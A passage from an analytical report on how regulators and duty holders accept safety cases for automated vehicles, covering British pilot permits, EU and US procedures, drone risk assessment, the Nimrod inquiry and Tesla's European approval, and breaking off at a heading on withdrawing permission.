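The special order is necessary because British law is written for vehicles with drivers. For instance, one rule restricts leaving a motor vehicle unattended, and an empty shuttle would break it on every trip. The vehicle also needs ordinary approval and registration. The Department warns that designs without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval under the current routes, so the first driverless services will probably use vehicles with a steering wheel.

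Before the formal assessment, the VCA checks whether the applicant seems capable enough to continue, and may ask for a demonstration. It then audits the company's processes and how staff carry them out, assesses the evidence in the safety case, and runs spot tests of the automated driving system on roads, on tracks and in simulation. The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

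The operator undergoes a separate assessment, first on paper and then on site. It must show, among other things, that it can detect and respond to problems during a journey. Remote staff are allowed only to advise the vehicle. For the shuttle, an inspector might watch the control room deal with a simulated breakdown at the station and time the response. This would show whether help comes as quickly as the software supplier assumes, which someone reviewing only the vehicle could miss.

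An applicant can ask for an alternative assessment if a listed one is not feasible or appropriate. It has to explain why the listed assessment is unsuitable and how the alternative is equivalent. For example, if the shuttle uses a new kind of sensor that the usual standards don't cover, the manufacturer might offer a longer series of track trials against a reference sensor. The VCA would decide whether to accept these trials, since the guidance does not define "equivalent".

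This flexibility suits new technology, because nobody can write a standard for a sensor that doesn't exist yet. It also means two companies could face tests of different difficulty. The VCA could limit that risk by publishing each alternative it accepts and its reasons for accepting it, leaving out any confidential details.

### Local consent

DVSA can't issue a passenger permit for a taxi-like service without the consent of every taxi licensing authority in whose area it would run. A bus-like service needs consent only where a public body controls the bus network by franchise, which in March 2026 meant London and Greater Manchester. The shuttle company could therefore run a service to the station in most towns without local consent. If it let passengers book individual trips to any address, it would probably need consent.

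DVSA also consults the road authorities and emergency services that the proposed service would substantially affect. Their concerns can lead to delay, extra conditions or refusal. Local officials may know that ambulances use the station road as a short cut, which neither the manufacturer nor the VCA would learn from a safety case about the vehicle. But a licensing authority could withhold consent to protect local taxi drivers, and a service that crosses three districts needs consent from each district's licensing authority.

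Before the Act takes full effect, permits are likely to last no more than 12 to 18 months. A wrongly granted permit would therefore expire fairly soon, but the company has to invest without knowing whether it can keep operating after its permit ends.

Waymo announced in October 2025 that it planned to carry passengers in London in 2026, and the British developer Wayve has planned a London pilot with Uber. The Department's guidance does not state how many applications or decisions there have been. It also does not commit the agencies to publishing refusals or the reasons for them, although it says the Department wants to gather data for public scrutiny of the regulatory approach. The reasons for an early refusal would be especially useful for that scrutiny, because they would show other applicants how strong a safety case has to be.

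### The European Union's existing procedure

The EU has had its own procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under Regulation 2022/1426. The system must meet driving requirements and pass tests, and the manufacturer must submit documents demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The EU says it requires both because these systems are complex. As under the UN regulation, the authority audits the safety management system, assesses the safety concept, checks the credibility of simulations and runs its own tests.

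The European regulation covers vehicles that need no driver while the system is in use, such as shuttles on set routes, trucks that drive between hubs and cars that park themselves. The UN regulation also covers systems that hand control back to a person, so assessors have to examine whether that person will be ready to take over.

EU type approval determines whether a manufacturer can put a vehicle on the market, while member states decide where driverless vehicles may run. In Germany, a company also needs the relevant German state to approve its operating area. If the shuttle company bought an approved vehicle, it would only have to justify the route. But the authority that approved the vehicle may never have seen the station road, so the local authority has to notice any differences between the road and the conditions the manufacturer tested.

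### Self-certification in the United States

Sidley reported in March 2026 that the United States had no comparable federal regulation for automated driving. Federal standards mainly cover equipment, such as brakes and lights. If the shuttle has the usual controls and meets these standards, its manufacturer can certify and sell it without showing the federal government a safety case.

A shuttle without a brake pedal may need an exemption, because some standards are written for vehicles with a human driver. NHTSA has proposed changing several of these standards, but *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* reports that the amendments on transmission controls and brakes were still proposals in July 2026.

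Before granting an exemption for commercial use, NHTSA must publish the application, invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest. It must also find that the application meets one of four grounds, one of which is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption. Removing a pedal can therefore bring federal scrutiny that a vehicle with the same software and a pedal would avoid, even if nobody would have used the pedal.

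NHTSA has changed how it handles these exemptions. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that a single set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life is often impractical, because the software and the places where it operates keep changing. The agency intends to base the first authorisation on what the system can already do, then alter it as the system develops or problems appear. The shuttle might start on the campus and get permission for the station road later.

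Reviewers can judge present abilities more reliably than future ones, so this is an improvement. But the agency also wants to be able to expand an authorisation quickly, so people might comment on a slow campus service and later encounter a much larger and faster one that they had no chance to comment on.

Companies can use a simpler exemption for research or demonstrations. NHTSA granted it to more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025, for projects in 31 states, and opened it to American-built vehicles in April 2025.

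The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that safety cases fit badly with American law. Federal safety standards have to be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether its vehicle complies. Rules on safety cases and safety management systems instead regulate a company's internal processes, and the result depends on the reviewer's judgement. The Alliance says third-party review doesn't remove this subjectivity. The Alliance still supported the vote for the global regulation, and suggested that other kinds of federal rule could require documentation and reporting.

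The Alliance is right that assessing a safety case is subjective. Two competent assessors can disagree about a safety case but would seldom disagree about a measured braking distance. But the Alliance also says that researchers are still working out how to measure competent human driving. Until they succeed, an objective standard can cover only part of what makes driving safe, and self-certification leaves the rest to the manufacturer unless a state intervenes.

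The United States does not reject advance approval in principle. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* notes that nobody may sell a new vehicle there without an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency. Advance checks are much easier for emissions than for driving because laboratories can measure exhaust gases repeatably.

Self-certification lets a good system reach the road quickly, and the regulator does not have to judge technology that the manufacturer understands better. However, the first people outside the company to discover a flaw may be those it injures. NHTSA has started work on performance requirements for automated driving and is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case as a possible chapter of the guidance, with public comments open until 31 July 2027.

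### California's permits

Some states require permission of their own. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which considers passenger safety.

Under California's deployment rules, which took effect in 2018, a manufacturer had to describe where and when its vehicles could operate, summarise its testing, and certify that it was satisfied they were safe for public roads. The DMV could refuse a permit, a check that the federal system lacked. But the manufacturer made the main safety judgment itself, and the rules did not state how much risk was acceptable.

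In April 2025 the DMV proposed minimum testing distances of 50,000 miles at each stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. A minimum is easy to check and stops a company from applying after a few weeks on quiet streets, but it is weak evidence of safety. A company that drives 50,000 miles without a crash can be 95% confident only that its vehicles crash less than once every 17,000 miles or so. American drivers typically go several hundred thousand miles between police-recorded crashes.

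California gives cities less power than Britain gives its licensing authorities. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected that the vehicles got in the way of firefighters, but they had no veto. Deciding at state level prevents one city from blocking a service that crosses its boundary, but it also gives less weight to the people who have to deal with vehicles that obstruct emergency crews.

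### How drone regulators fix the level of proof

Drone regulators rely less on judging a free-form argument. Many use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which sets in advance how much an operator has to prove at each level of risk. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed the method. The EU uses it for drone flights of intermediate risk, and Britain's CAA introduced its own version in April 2025.

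Take a delivery drone two metres across that flies at up to 30 metres per second over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. Under version 2.5 of SORA, the assessment would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator looks up the drone's size, speed and the population density in a table, which gives a ground risk class of 6.
2. It adds a parachute. If the parachute meets the method's medium standard, the class falls to 5.
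3. It assesses the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. In this case, the chance is low.
4. A second table combines the two risks into one of six levels. The drone comes out at level IV. Without the parachute, it would have been at level V.
5. The level determines how strictly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives, including competent maintenance and trained crew.

The objective for maintenance shows how the burden of proof grows.

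| Level | Assurance needed | What this means for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Low | Declare that the maintenance meets the objective |
| III and IV | Medium | Provide supporting evidence |
| V and VI | High | Have a competent third party validate it |

The operator can work out these demands before it buys the drone, and can see that a parachute would remove the need for an independent check. A regulator can process many applications because its staff don't have to decide each time how much evidence is enough. Two inspectors with the same application should also reach similar answers, although they may still disagree about whether a particular piece of evidence is good.

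The method gives some crude results. It would put the drone in a lower class over a suburb with 4,900 people per square kilometre than over one with 5,100, although the risk is almost the same. An operator can exploit this by choosing a population map with convenient boundaries. Like the British military's grid, the method can also miss a large combined risk, for example if a hundred companies each fly an acceptable service over the same school.

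SORA works as well as it does because the harm from a falling drone depends mostly on its weight, its speed and the number of people underneath, all of which a regulator can find out without understanding the software. A shuttle travels among people all the time, and the danger depends on what its software does when someone steps into the road. The authority can't tell from the shuttle's weight and speed whether it will recognise a child in a dark coat, so it still needs an argument, supported by evidence, that the shuttle will.

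Other parts of a vehicle's safety case, such as maintenance, staff training and the radio link to the control room, would suit fixed levels better. A regulator could accept a maintenance declaration from the operator of a shuttle that never exceeds 10 km/h, but require an independent maintenance check for a 40-tonne truck on a motorway. Assessors would then have more time for the software. The British pilot guidance takes a small step towards such levels. It calls for more detailed security evidence from higher-risk operators, such as those with more vehicles or more control over them. It does not define the levels, so the shuttle operator would have to ask DVSA how much evidence is enough.

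## Why do acceptance decisions go wrong?

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's inquiry (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before, and the people who signed it had accepted the risk from that pipe.

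### The Nimrod safety case

The Ministry of Defence introduced its safety case regime for military aircraft only in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. By then the Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) describes how three organisations shared the work on its safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, identified and assessed the hazards. The ministry's Nimrod project team dealt with those that BAE Systems had left unresolved. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

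The pipe carried hot air from the engines past places where fuel could collect. Engineers later equipped the aircraft to refuel in flight, which gave fuel new ways to escape, and XV230 had refuelled shortly before the fire. A competent search for hazards should have found that escaped fuel could reach the hot pipe. There had also been a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod.

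BAE Systems listed the fire hazard but never properly assessed it. When the company handed over its work in 2004, about 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% had no risk classification, and the fire hazard was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately not told its customer how much was unfinished. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, and it signed the work off without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading any of them. The project team later classed the fire hazard as tolerable.

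This safety case nominally had an author, a customer who checked it and an independent adviser. Suppose each had a 70% chance of noticing that the fire hazard was unassessed. If they had worked independently, the chance that all three would miss it would have been under 3%. But the customer and the adviser relied on the author, so the chance would have been closer to 30%.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The underlying problem was that most people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

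The *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) recommended replacing safety cases with shorter "Risk Cases", to remind the people writing them that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Risk Cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. "Home-grown" matters most, because the people who fly and maintain an aircraft know things about it that a contractor may not. In a statement that December, the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and the duty holder structure that British military aviation still uses. The ministry changed its approach to safety cases but continued to call them by that name.

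The dangerous design that led to the Nimrod accident was decades older than the aircraft's safety case, which was a missed chance to discover it. The safety case may also have done some harm, since a signed safety case gives people a reason to stop looking for hazards. Critics sometimes cite Nimrod as evidence against safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, for example, overstates Haddon-Cave's finding when it says he considered the use of safety cases a major contributor to the accident.

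### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson of MIT, whose approach the DeepMind reviewers borrowed, argues that the method is at fault as well as how people apply it. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) starts with confirmation bias, which Waymo tries to counter by listing the limitations of its evidence. A safety case gives its writers the goal of showing that a system is safe. Engineers already believe this about their own designs, so an argument for safety mostly repeats what they have thought of. Leveson thinks safety analysis adds something only when it aims to show that the system is unsafe.

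The campus shuttle's brakes acted late in 3 of 60 test runs. An author who needs to support the claim "the shuttle stops in time" may suspect the timing equipment, while someone trying to show that the shuttle is dangerous would repeat the runs on a cold morning with a full load.

Leveson has also suggested that confirmation bias spreads to the regulator, who reads the developer's argument and adopts its outlook instead of challenging it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

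Some specialists doubt that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from this bias if it is such a big problem. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew assessors who had worked both with and without safety cases, sometimes on the same equipment, and saw no systematic difference in their approach.

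These are one or two people's impressions, and a shared bias is hard to see from inside a profession. Ladkin's question has also aged badly. The Boeing 737 MAX passed civil certification, with Boeing employees doing much of the checking on the regulator's behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. This supports part of Ladkin's point, since it shows that the bias isn't peculiar to safety cases, but people who rely on safety cases are still exposed to it.

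Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who develop safety case methods, reject the criticism that developers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. The usual remedies are independent review, a deliberate search for counter-evidence, and a safety case that engineers maintain while they design the system.

Independent review is the most common safeguard and the easiest to fake. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but the adviser hadn't read the reports, so its independence didn't help. A duty holder could ask a reviewer to name the most serious error they found and explain how the developer corrected it. If the reviewer can't name one, either the safety case is unusually good or the reviewer didn't read it closely.

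Searching for counter-evidence answers Leveson more directly, because it gives someone the goal that Leveson recommends. The defeaters and counter-cases of Assurance 2.0 are one way to organise the search. It also helps to search before writing the argument. If a team first tries to find every way the shuttle could hurt someone, it has to address what it found when it writes the argument. Leveson and the defenders of safety cases are fairly close on this point. They disagree mainly about whether people under pressure to finish will search properly when the argument is what they have to deliver.

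Maintaining the safety case during design helps because a hazard is easiest to remove before the system is built. Moving the shuttle's camera on a drawing takes little work, but moving it on 50 finished vehicles could delay the launch. By the time anyone wrote the Nimrod's safety case, fixing the hot pipe meant modifying or restricting a fleet in constant use, which gave everyone a reason to find the risk tolerable. Maintaining the case during design is not an option for a system that already exists.

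### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases deliver their claimed benefits. Habli and colleagues note that proponents have made many such claims and that some people question whether the work is worth its substantial cost. They add that the same question applies to any safety activity, and few are better supported. That is a fair reason not to single out safety cases, but it doesn't settle whether they are worth the cost.

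There is also little research on the details of assurance cases. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* found little earlier work on what safety experts thought of them. Graydon and Holloway, who gave counterexamples to 12 methods of calculating confidence, looked for evidence that any such method was trustworthy. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they write that the methods' inventors usually offer an example with a plausible result, and seldom a controlled experiment or a historical study.

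Comparing accident rates before and after an industry adopts safety cases would not show whether safety cases reduce accidents. After the Piper Alpha fire, Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, only some of which concerned safety cases. Companies refitted their platforms and a new regulator took over at about the same time. If accidents fell, any of these changes could have been the reason.

Serious accidents are also too rare for a simple comparison between industries to show reliably whether safety cases work. Suppose two similar industries would each average 10 serious accidents a decade, and one adopts safety cases that prevent 30% of them, reducing its average to about 7. There is still more than a one in four probability that, by chance, this industry will have at least as many accidents in a decade as the other, and a researcher might conclude that safety cases do nothing.

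Researchers could test Leveson's claim about regulators by giving two groups of assessors the same system with the same hidden flaw. One group would get a safety case, the other would get the raw test reports and a checklist, and the researchers would count how many assessors in each group found the flaw. This would be easier to study than whether the shuttle's passengers were any safer, which the experiment would not show.

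The 2018 study lists the criticism that a safety case depends on the regulator's culture to be of any value. If so, an average effect across all industries would mean little, because a safety case could help a sceptical regulator who has time to read it and harm a busy one who finds it reassuring. Until better evidence exists, a duty holder who has not read a system's safety case should give little weight to its acceptance.

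### Tesla's application in Europe

Tesla's attempt to get its driving software approved across the European Union is a current example of decision-making under pressure and largely in secret. The software is a driver assistance system, and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, states that it does not make a car self-driving and that the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. RDW therefore did not decide whether the car could be trusted to drive alone. Nobody has shown that RDW's decision was wrong, but the example is useful for understanding how authorities reach and defend a decision.

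Tesla sold the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Existing EU rules allow hands-free systems only on motorways, so Tesla needed an exemption for city streets and other roads. RDW approved the system in April 2026 after more than 18 months of tests on tracks and public roads. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, but other member states could recognise it, and RDW is seeking EU-wide approval.

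RDW had allowed drivers to set the car to exceed the speed limit by as much as 50%, which other countries soon questioned. A Swedish investigator was "quite surprised" to learn that the car could break the limit at all, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s FSD rollout in Europe runs into the regulator scepticism*. In a letter of 30 April, Sweden's transport administration proposed voting against EU approval unless Tesla disabled the function, as APA's *Schweden zweifelt an Teslas Fahrerassistenzsystem FSD* (2026) reports. France also objected to the speeding, and to weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention.

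In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 50 km/h, this lowers the maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h, and the braking distance from 2.25 times to 1.21 times what a car needs at the limit. Tesla also tightened driver monitoring. Review by other countries therefore made the system safer than the version RDW first accepted, though a 10% margin still falls short of what the Swedish administration had asked for.

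### Poor evidence that few people can check

In a presentation sent to Swedish officials, Tesla claimed that cars using Full Self-Driving in the United States travelled more than seven times as far between crashes as the average driver. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag went off for its own cars, but compared them with a rate for other drivers that included much milder crashes. If one crash in four sets off an airbag, a car that is as safe as the average will look four times as safe on this measure. The average American vehicle is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks newer safety features.

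The presentation also said the system could have saved 32,000 lives. That figure assumes a Tesla would replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla would be at least seven times as safe. Ten of the 11 traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised Tesla's figures, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

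RDW replied that it had run its own tests and does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. It later denied that Tesla had misled it, and said it had relied partly on data from Tesla (NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026)). The two statements are compatible if the data came from the approval tests, which RDW says it checked. Norway's road authority, which has seen some of the Dutch material, supports this reading. It says the data are less flattering than those on Tesla's website.

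RDW also reported in June that about 40,000 Dutch cars with the system had covered roughly 24 million km without significant incidents. This is reassuring about faults that would show up every few thousand kilometres, but it is almost no evidence about the risk of death. Dutch roads have roughly one death per 200 million km, so ordinary drivers would have an 89% chance of covering the same distance without one.

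A separate Tesla study of European data compared the company's own trained test drivers, using the system, with ordinary owners driving by hand. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Claims Journal, found that the test drivers had covered too few miles to compare crash rates. Tesla instead counted events such as hard braking, honking and low use of indicators. Seven researchers who examined the method said that honking and indicator use are poor signs of danger, and that the study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

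Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but in September it responded publicly with new figures, reported in Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Tesla counted 12 collisions in cars using the supervised self-driving system and 627 in manually driven Teslas across five European countries between April and August. It calculated that cars using the system had 4.1 times fewer collisions for the distance driven.

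This is better evidence because it compares Teslas with Teslas on European roads. Twelve collisions is a small number, but allowing for chance still puts the true ratio between about 2.3 and 8, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A more likely explanation is that drivers choose when to use the system. If they switch it off in snow or at awkward junctions, the hardest driving is counted as manual, which makes manual driving look worse. Tesla collected the data after the Dutch approval, so the data cannot have justified that decision.

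Outsiders can't settle these questions because RDW has not released its test results or explained how it judged them. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. In April 2025, a Tesla employee wanted RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and wrote that Tesla could not provide more information until the matter was clear. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Authorities in six other European countries also declined to publish.

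A competitor would probably gain little from learning how many times the system failed to notice a cyclist in RDW's tests. Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor who has helped to write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason to keep details of the testing and the system's performance secret. Tesla itself weakened the case for secrecy by publishing the dashboard containing its European study, which it called a key piece of evidence for the Dutch approval.

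Without the test results, the public has only RDW's conclusions. RDW's general manager had told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively" (ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*). But RDW's conclusions changed from April, when it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, to June, when it called the system at least as safe. RDW may simply have chosen more cautious words, but nobody outside it can tell.

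### Relying on the applicant's expertise

An authority usually knows less about a new system than the company that built it. The Nimrod project team had the same problem with BAE Systems, and Haddon-Cave criticised the team for failing to act as an "intelligent customer", one who knows enough to question what it is buying. *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases* says that wherever standards set goals instead of detailed rules, someone receiving the safety case has to understand what affects confidence in the argument, such as how new the approach is and how experienced the people are.

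In emails that Reuters obtained, Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an RDW inspector travelling to watch the tests, and RDW offered to monitor some of them remotely. Tesla also resisted a meeting about its process for over-the-air software updates. An RDW employee replied that the authority didn't want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question the quality of the process (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*).

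Remote monitoring can be adequate for a simple braking test, but an inspector on the track is more likely to notice that staff have restarted the software between runs, or that every cyclist in the test wears a bright jacket. The reply about updates is more worrying, because updates determine whether the software on the road next year is still what RDW tested. However, the emails cover only part of an 18-month review, and RDW may have examined the update process at another time.

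Authorities could reduce this dependence by sharing specialists. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, for everything from components to whole vehicles, but few can involve software this complex. A team serving several countries would see more such systems and would not have to learn about each one mainly from its maker.

### Commercial and political pressure

In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical for our leadership", and that the leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the authority by whether it met that date. In April 2025, Tesla objected to an invoice of €365,000 for five months of work and said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account of the work of every RDW employee on the project. At an assumed €150 an hour, the invoice covers about three people working full time,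 which is not excessive for a new kind of system. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might "adjust or reduce the required effort".

Five experts on automated vehicle regulation read the emails for Reuters and had concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW says contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and does not compromise its independence. The emails show that Tesla pushed for a lighter review and that staff were accommodating, but not that RDW would have refused approval after a heavier one. Still, an applicant who can withhold payment has leverage over the reviewer, which a fixed fee paid in advance would remove.

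Tesla owners also put pressure on authorities in several countries by writing to them and quoting the company's statistics. A Tesla manager apologised to a Norwegian official for the emails and admitted that they usually don't help. After the first Reuters report, the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. Reopening it would have been awkward with 40,000 cars already on the road, which is a good reason to publish the evidence before an approval takes effect.

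The pressure on the Nimrod team was less visible. No one demanded a particular answer, so there were no threatening emails for an inquiry to find. Haddon-Cave described years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence, during which managers paid more attention to savings and deadlines than to airworthiness. The team was short of time and staff, treated the safety case as one more task to finish, and did not want to find that the fleet needed expensive work.

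### Many signatures and no owner

Three organisations endorsed the Nimrod's safety case, and each could believe that another had checked it. The result was much the same as at Uber before the Tempe crash, where no one had to take formal responsibility for the overall risk.

The way Tesla's approvals have spread could have the same effect. By late November, Italy's endorsement had brought the number of member states behind the system to 12 of 27 (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). Reuters found that other countries were relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide how to vote, so a mistake in that research could be repeated 12 times. The approvals would be much better evidence if each country had tested something different. Finland, for example, could have tested the system on its steep, winding roads, where its authority doubted that drivers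 could take over safely after a sudden mistake.

A committee of member states makes the EU decision. Approval requires votes from at least 15 states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The vote has been rescheduled several times and is now due on 15 December 2026. France said in September that it would run its own tests, and on 4 December its transport minister said that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026)). If the 12 states and France all vote yes, approval will still require at least two more states.

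A rejection would cancel the national approvals already granted and take a working feature away from owners in a dozen countries. This makes it harder to vote no, and harder still with each country that approves the system early. A committee that wanted to judge only the evidence would do better to vote before the cars are in use.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, complained in April that a committee meeting in private could approve hands-off driving in cities based on one country's decision (ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026)). If the committee approves the system and a car using it later hits a cyclist in Milan, the driver's legal responsibility will be considered first. Italy could say that it relied on the Dutch tests, and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, could say that the member states had voted. Each country could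 clarify its role by publishing, along with its vote, which tests it ran and which results it took from RDW.

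## What happens to the decision once the system is in use?

Each acceptance decision covers one version of a system, in conditions its assessors knew about, and both change. For example, EU member states are due to vote in December 2026 on a Tesla system that has changed since RDW accepted it in April. Drivers can no longer set it to exceed the speed limit by 50%.

The campus shuttle's documents list some foreseeable events that would reopen the decision, such as new detection software or a nursery on the campus. But the shuttle might also do something that isn't in the hazard log, such as braking for its own reflection in a new glass building, and the company will find out only if somebody is watching how the shuttle drives.

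### Limits on area and fleet size

A duty holder who is unsure about a system can accept a small operation first and expand it in stages. British regulators can do the same. According to the Department for Transport, a driverless pilot vehicle needs a special order with restrictions tailored to each deployment. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

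Each expansion needs its own decision, even if the vehicle stays the same. If the company ran five shuttles instead of one, the yearly chance that a shuttle would kill the attendant at the busiest crossing would rise from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The company should set the conditions for expanding before the first stage starts, because by the end of that stage it will have hired staff and promised a launch date.

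Regulators can also tighten the limits after a launch. In August 2023, after a driverless Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, California's DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The smaller fleet halved the public's exposure but could not remove unnoticed faults, one of which led to the end of Cruise's service two months later.

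### Indicators tied to claims

Somebody has to choose the threshold for each of the safety performance indicators that Wagner and Carlan propose attaching to claims.

Suppose the safety case claims that the shuttle detects pedestrians from at least 15 metres away, and allows for an average of four late detections a month. The company could review the claim in any month with nine or more. If the true rate stayed at four, chance alone would trigger a review about once every four years. If the rate doubled to eight, the company would have a 41% chance of noticing in the first month and a 79% chance within three.

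With a threshold of seven, the chance of noticing in the first month rises to 69%, but a false alarm would occur about every nine months. That is probably worth it if a review takes an engineer two days, but it might not be if each review stops the service.

If the shuttle's own software counts the late detections, the indicator will also leave out people the software never detected. To find those cases, the company would need someone to watch a random sample of the video, or a roadside camera that records pedestrians independently.

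### What British operators must report

Operators in the British pilot scheme have to report safety-relevant occurrences, including collisions and traffic infractions, as a condition of the special order. The exact list depends on the deployment.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Initial notification | Within 24 hours of learning of the occurrence |
| Short-term report | Within 30 days of learning of it |
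| Periodic report | At intervals set for each deployment |
| Initial notification of a cyber security incident | Within 72 hours of learning of it |

An operator that misses these reports could lose the order. A company with a passenger permit must also notify the regulator of critical incidents within 24 hours. These include any collision, and any dangerous occurrence that harmed nobody but could reasonably have led to a serious incident. Near misses are more common than injuries, so reporting them reveals patterns sooner. However, operators can only report the near misses they recognise, so a company that looks harder will seem to have more.

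US crash reporting requirements have become less demanding. In 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. In 2026 it sought to renew its reporting rules for three years, with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

The 2024 Act also requires the Secretary of State to publish conclusions every year on how authorised vehicles across Britain are performing and whether their performance is consistent with the Statement of Safety Principles. The first reporting period starts in the month when the first authorisation takes effect. The government aims to implement the Act in the second half of 2027, so the first assessment is unlikely before late 2028.

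If 9,000 vehicles in a fleet improve and 500 of one model get worse, the fleet-wide average may still look good. The report would be more useful if it gave separate results for each type of vehicle and major software version.

The Act also allows ministers to require police forces, councils and road authorities to report incidents they learn of through their work. This would give the regulator a source of information that the company doesn't control.

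### Must a manufacturer make every correction?

Under the new UN regulation, manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, according to UN News (2026). The draft guidance covers processes to identify, implement and track corrective actions that keep safety at an acceptable level (GlobalAutoRegs). Its drafters have disagreed about how much these duties require.

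In May 2026 the European Commission and its research centre proposed that manufacturers should analyse every occurrence, but could close one without making every correction they identified. Whether a correction had to be made first would depend on an overall assessment of the consequences and of the effect of making the change, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal.

Some corrections should be rejected because they could create a new hazard. Suppose an autonomous shuttle keeps braking hard for pigeons, and an engineer suggests making it ignore small objects close to the ground. The change would prevent passengers from falling, but the shuttle might then ignore a toddler who had tripped.

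The same wording could also protect a manufacturer that rejects a correction because it costs too much. Under ALARP, the manufacturer would have to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, while an "overall assessment" sets no such test. An authority could reduce this problem by treating each rejected correction as a residual risk, with a written reason, an owner and a review date.

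Another dispute concerns what manufacturers must report. When an automated system can't continue, it should reach a "mitigated risk condition", typically by stopping. SAE pointed out that the regulation does not require a report of this kind if the vehicle reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way (GlobalAutoRegs). If the shuttle stopped in the middle of a junction in fog and nobody hit it, the authority might never hear about it. In Britain, the passenger permit's rule on dangerous occurrences should cover this case.

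### Changing or withdrawing permission

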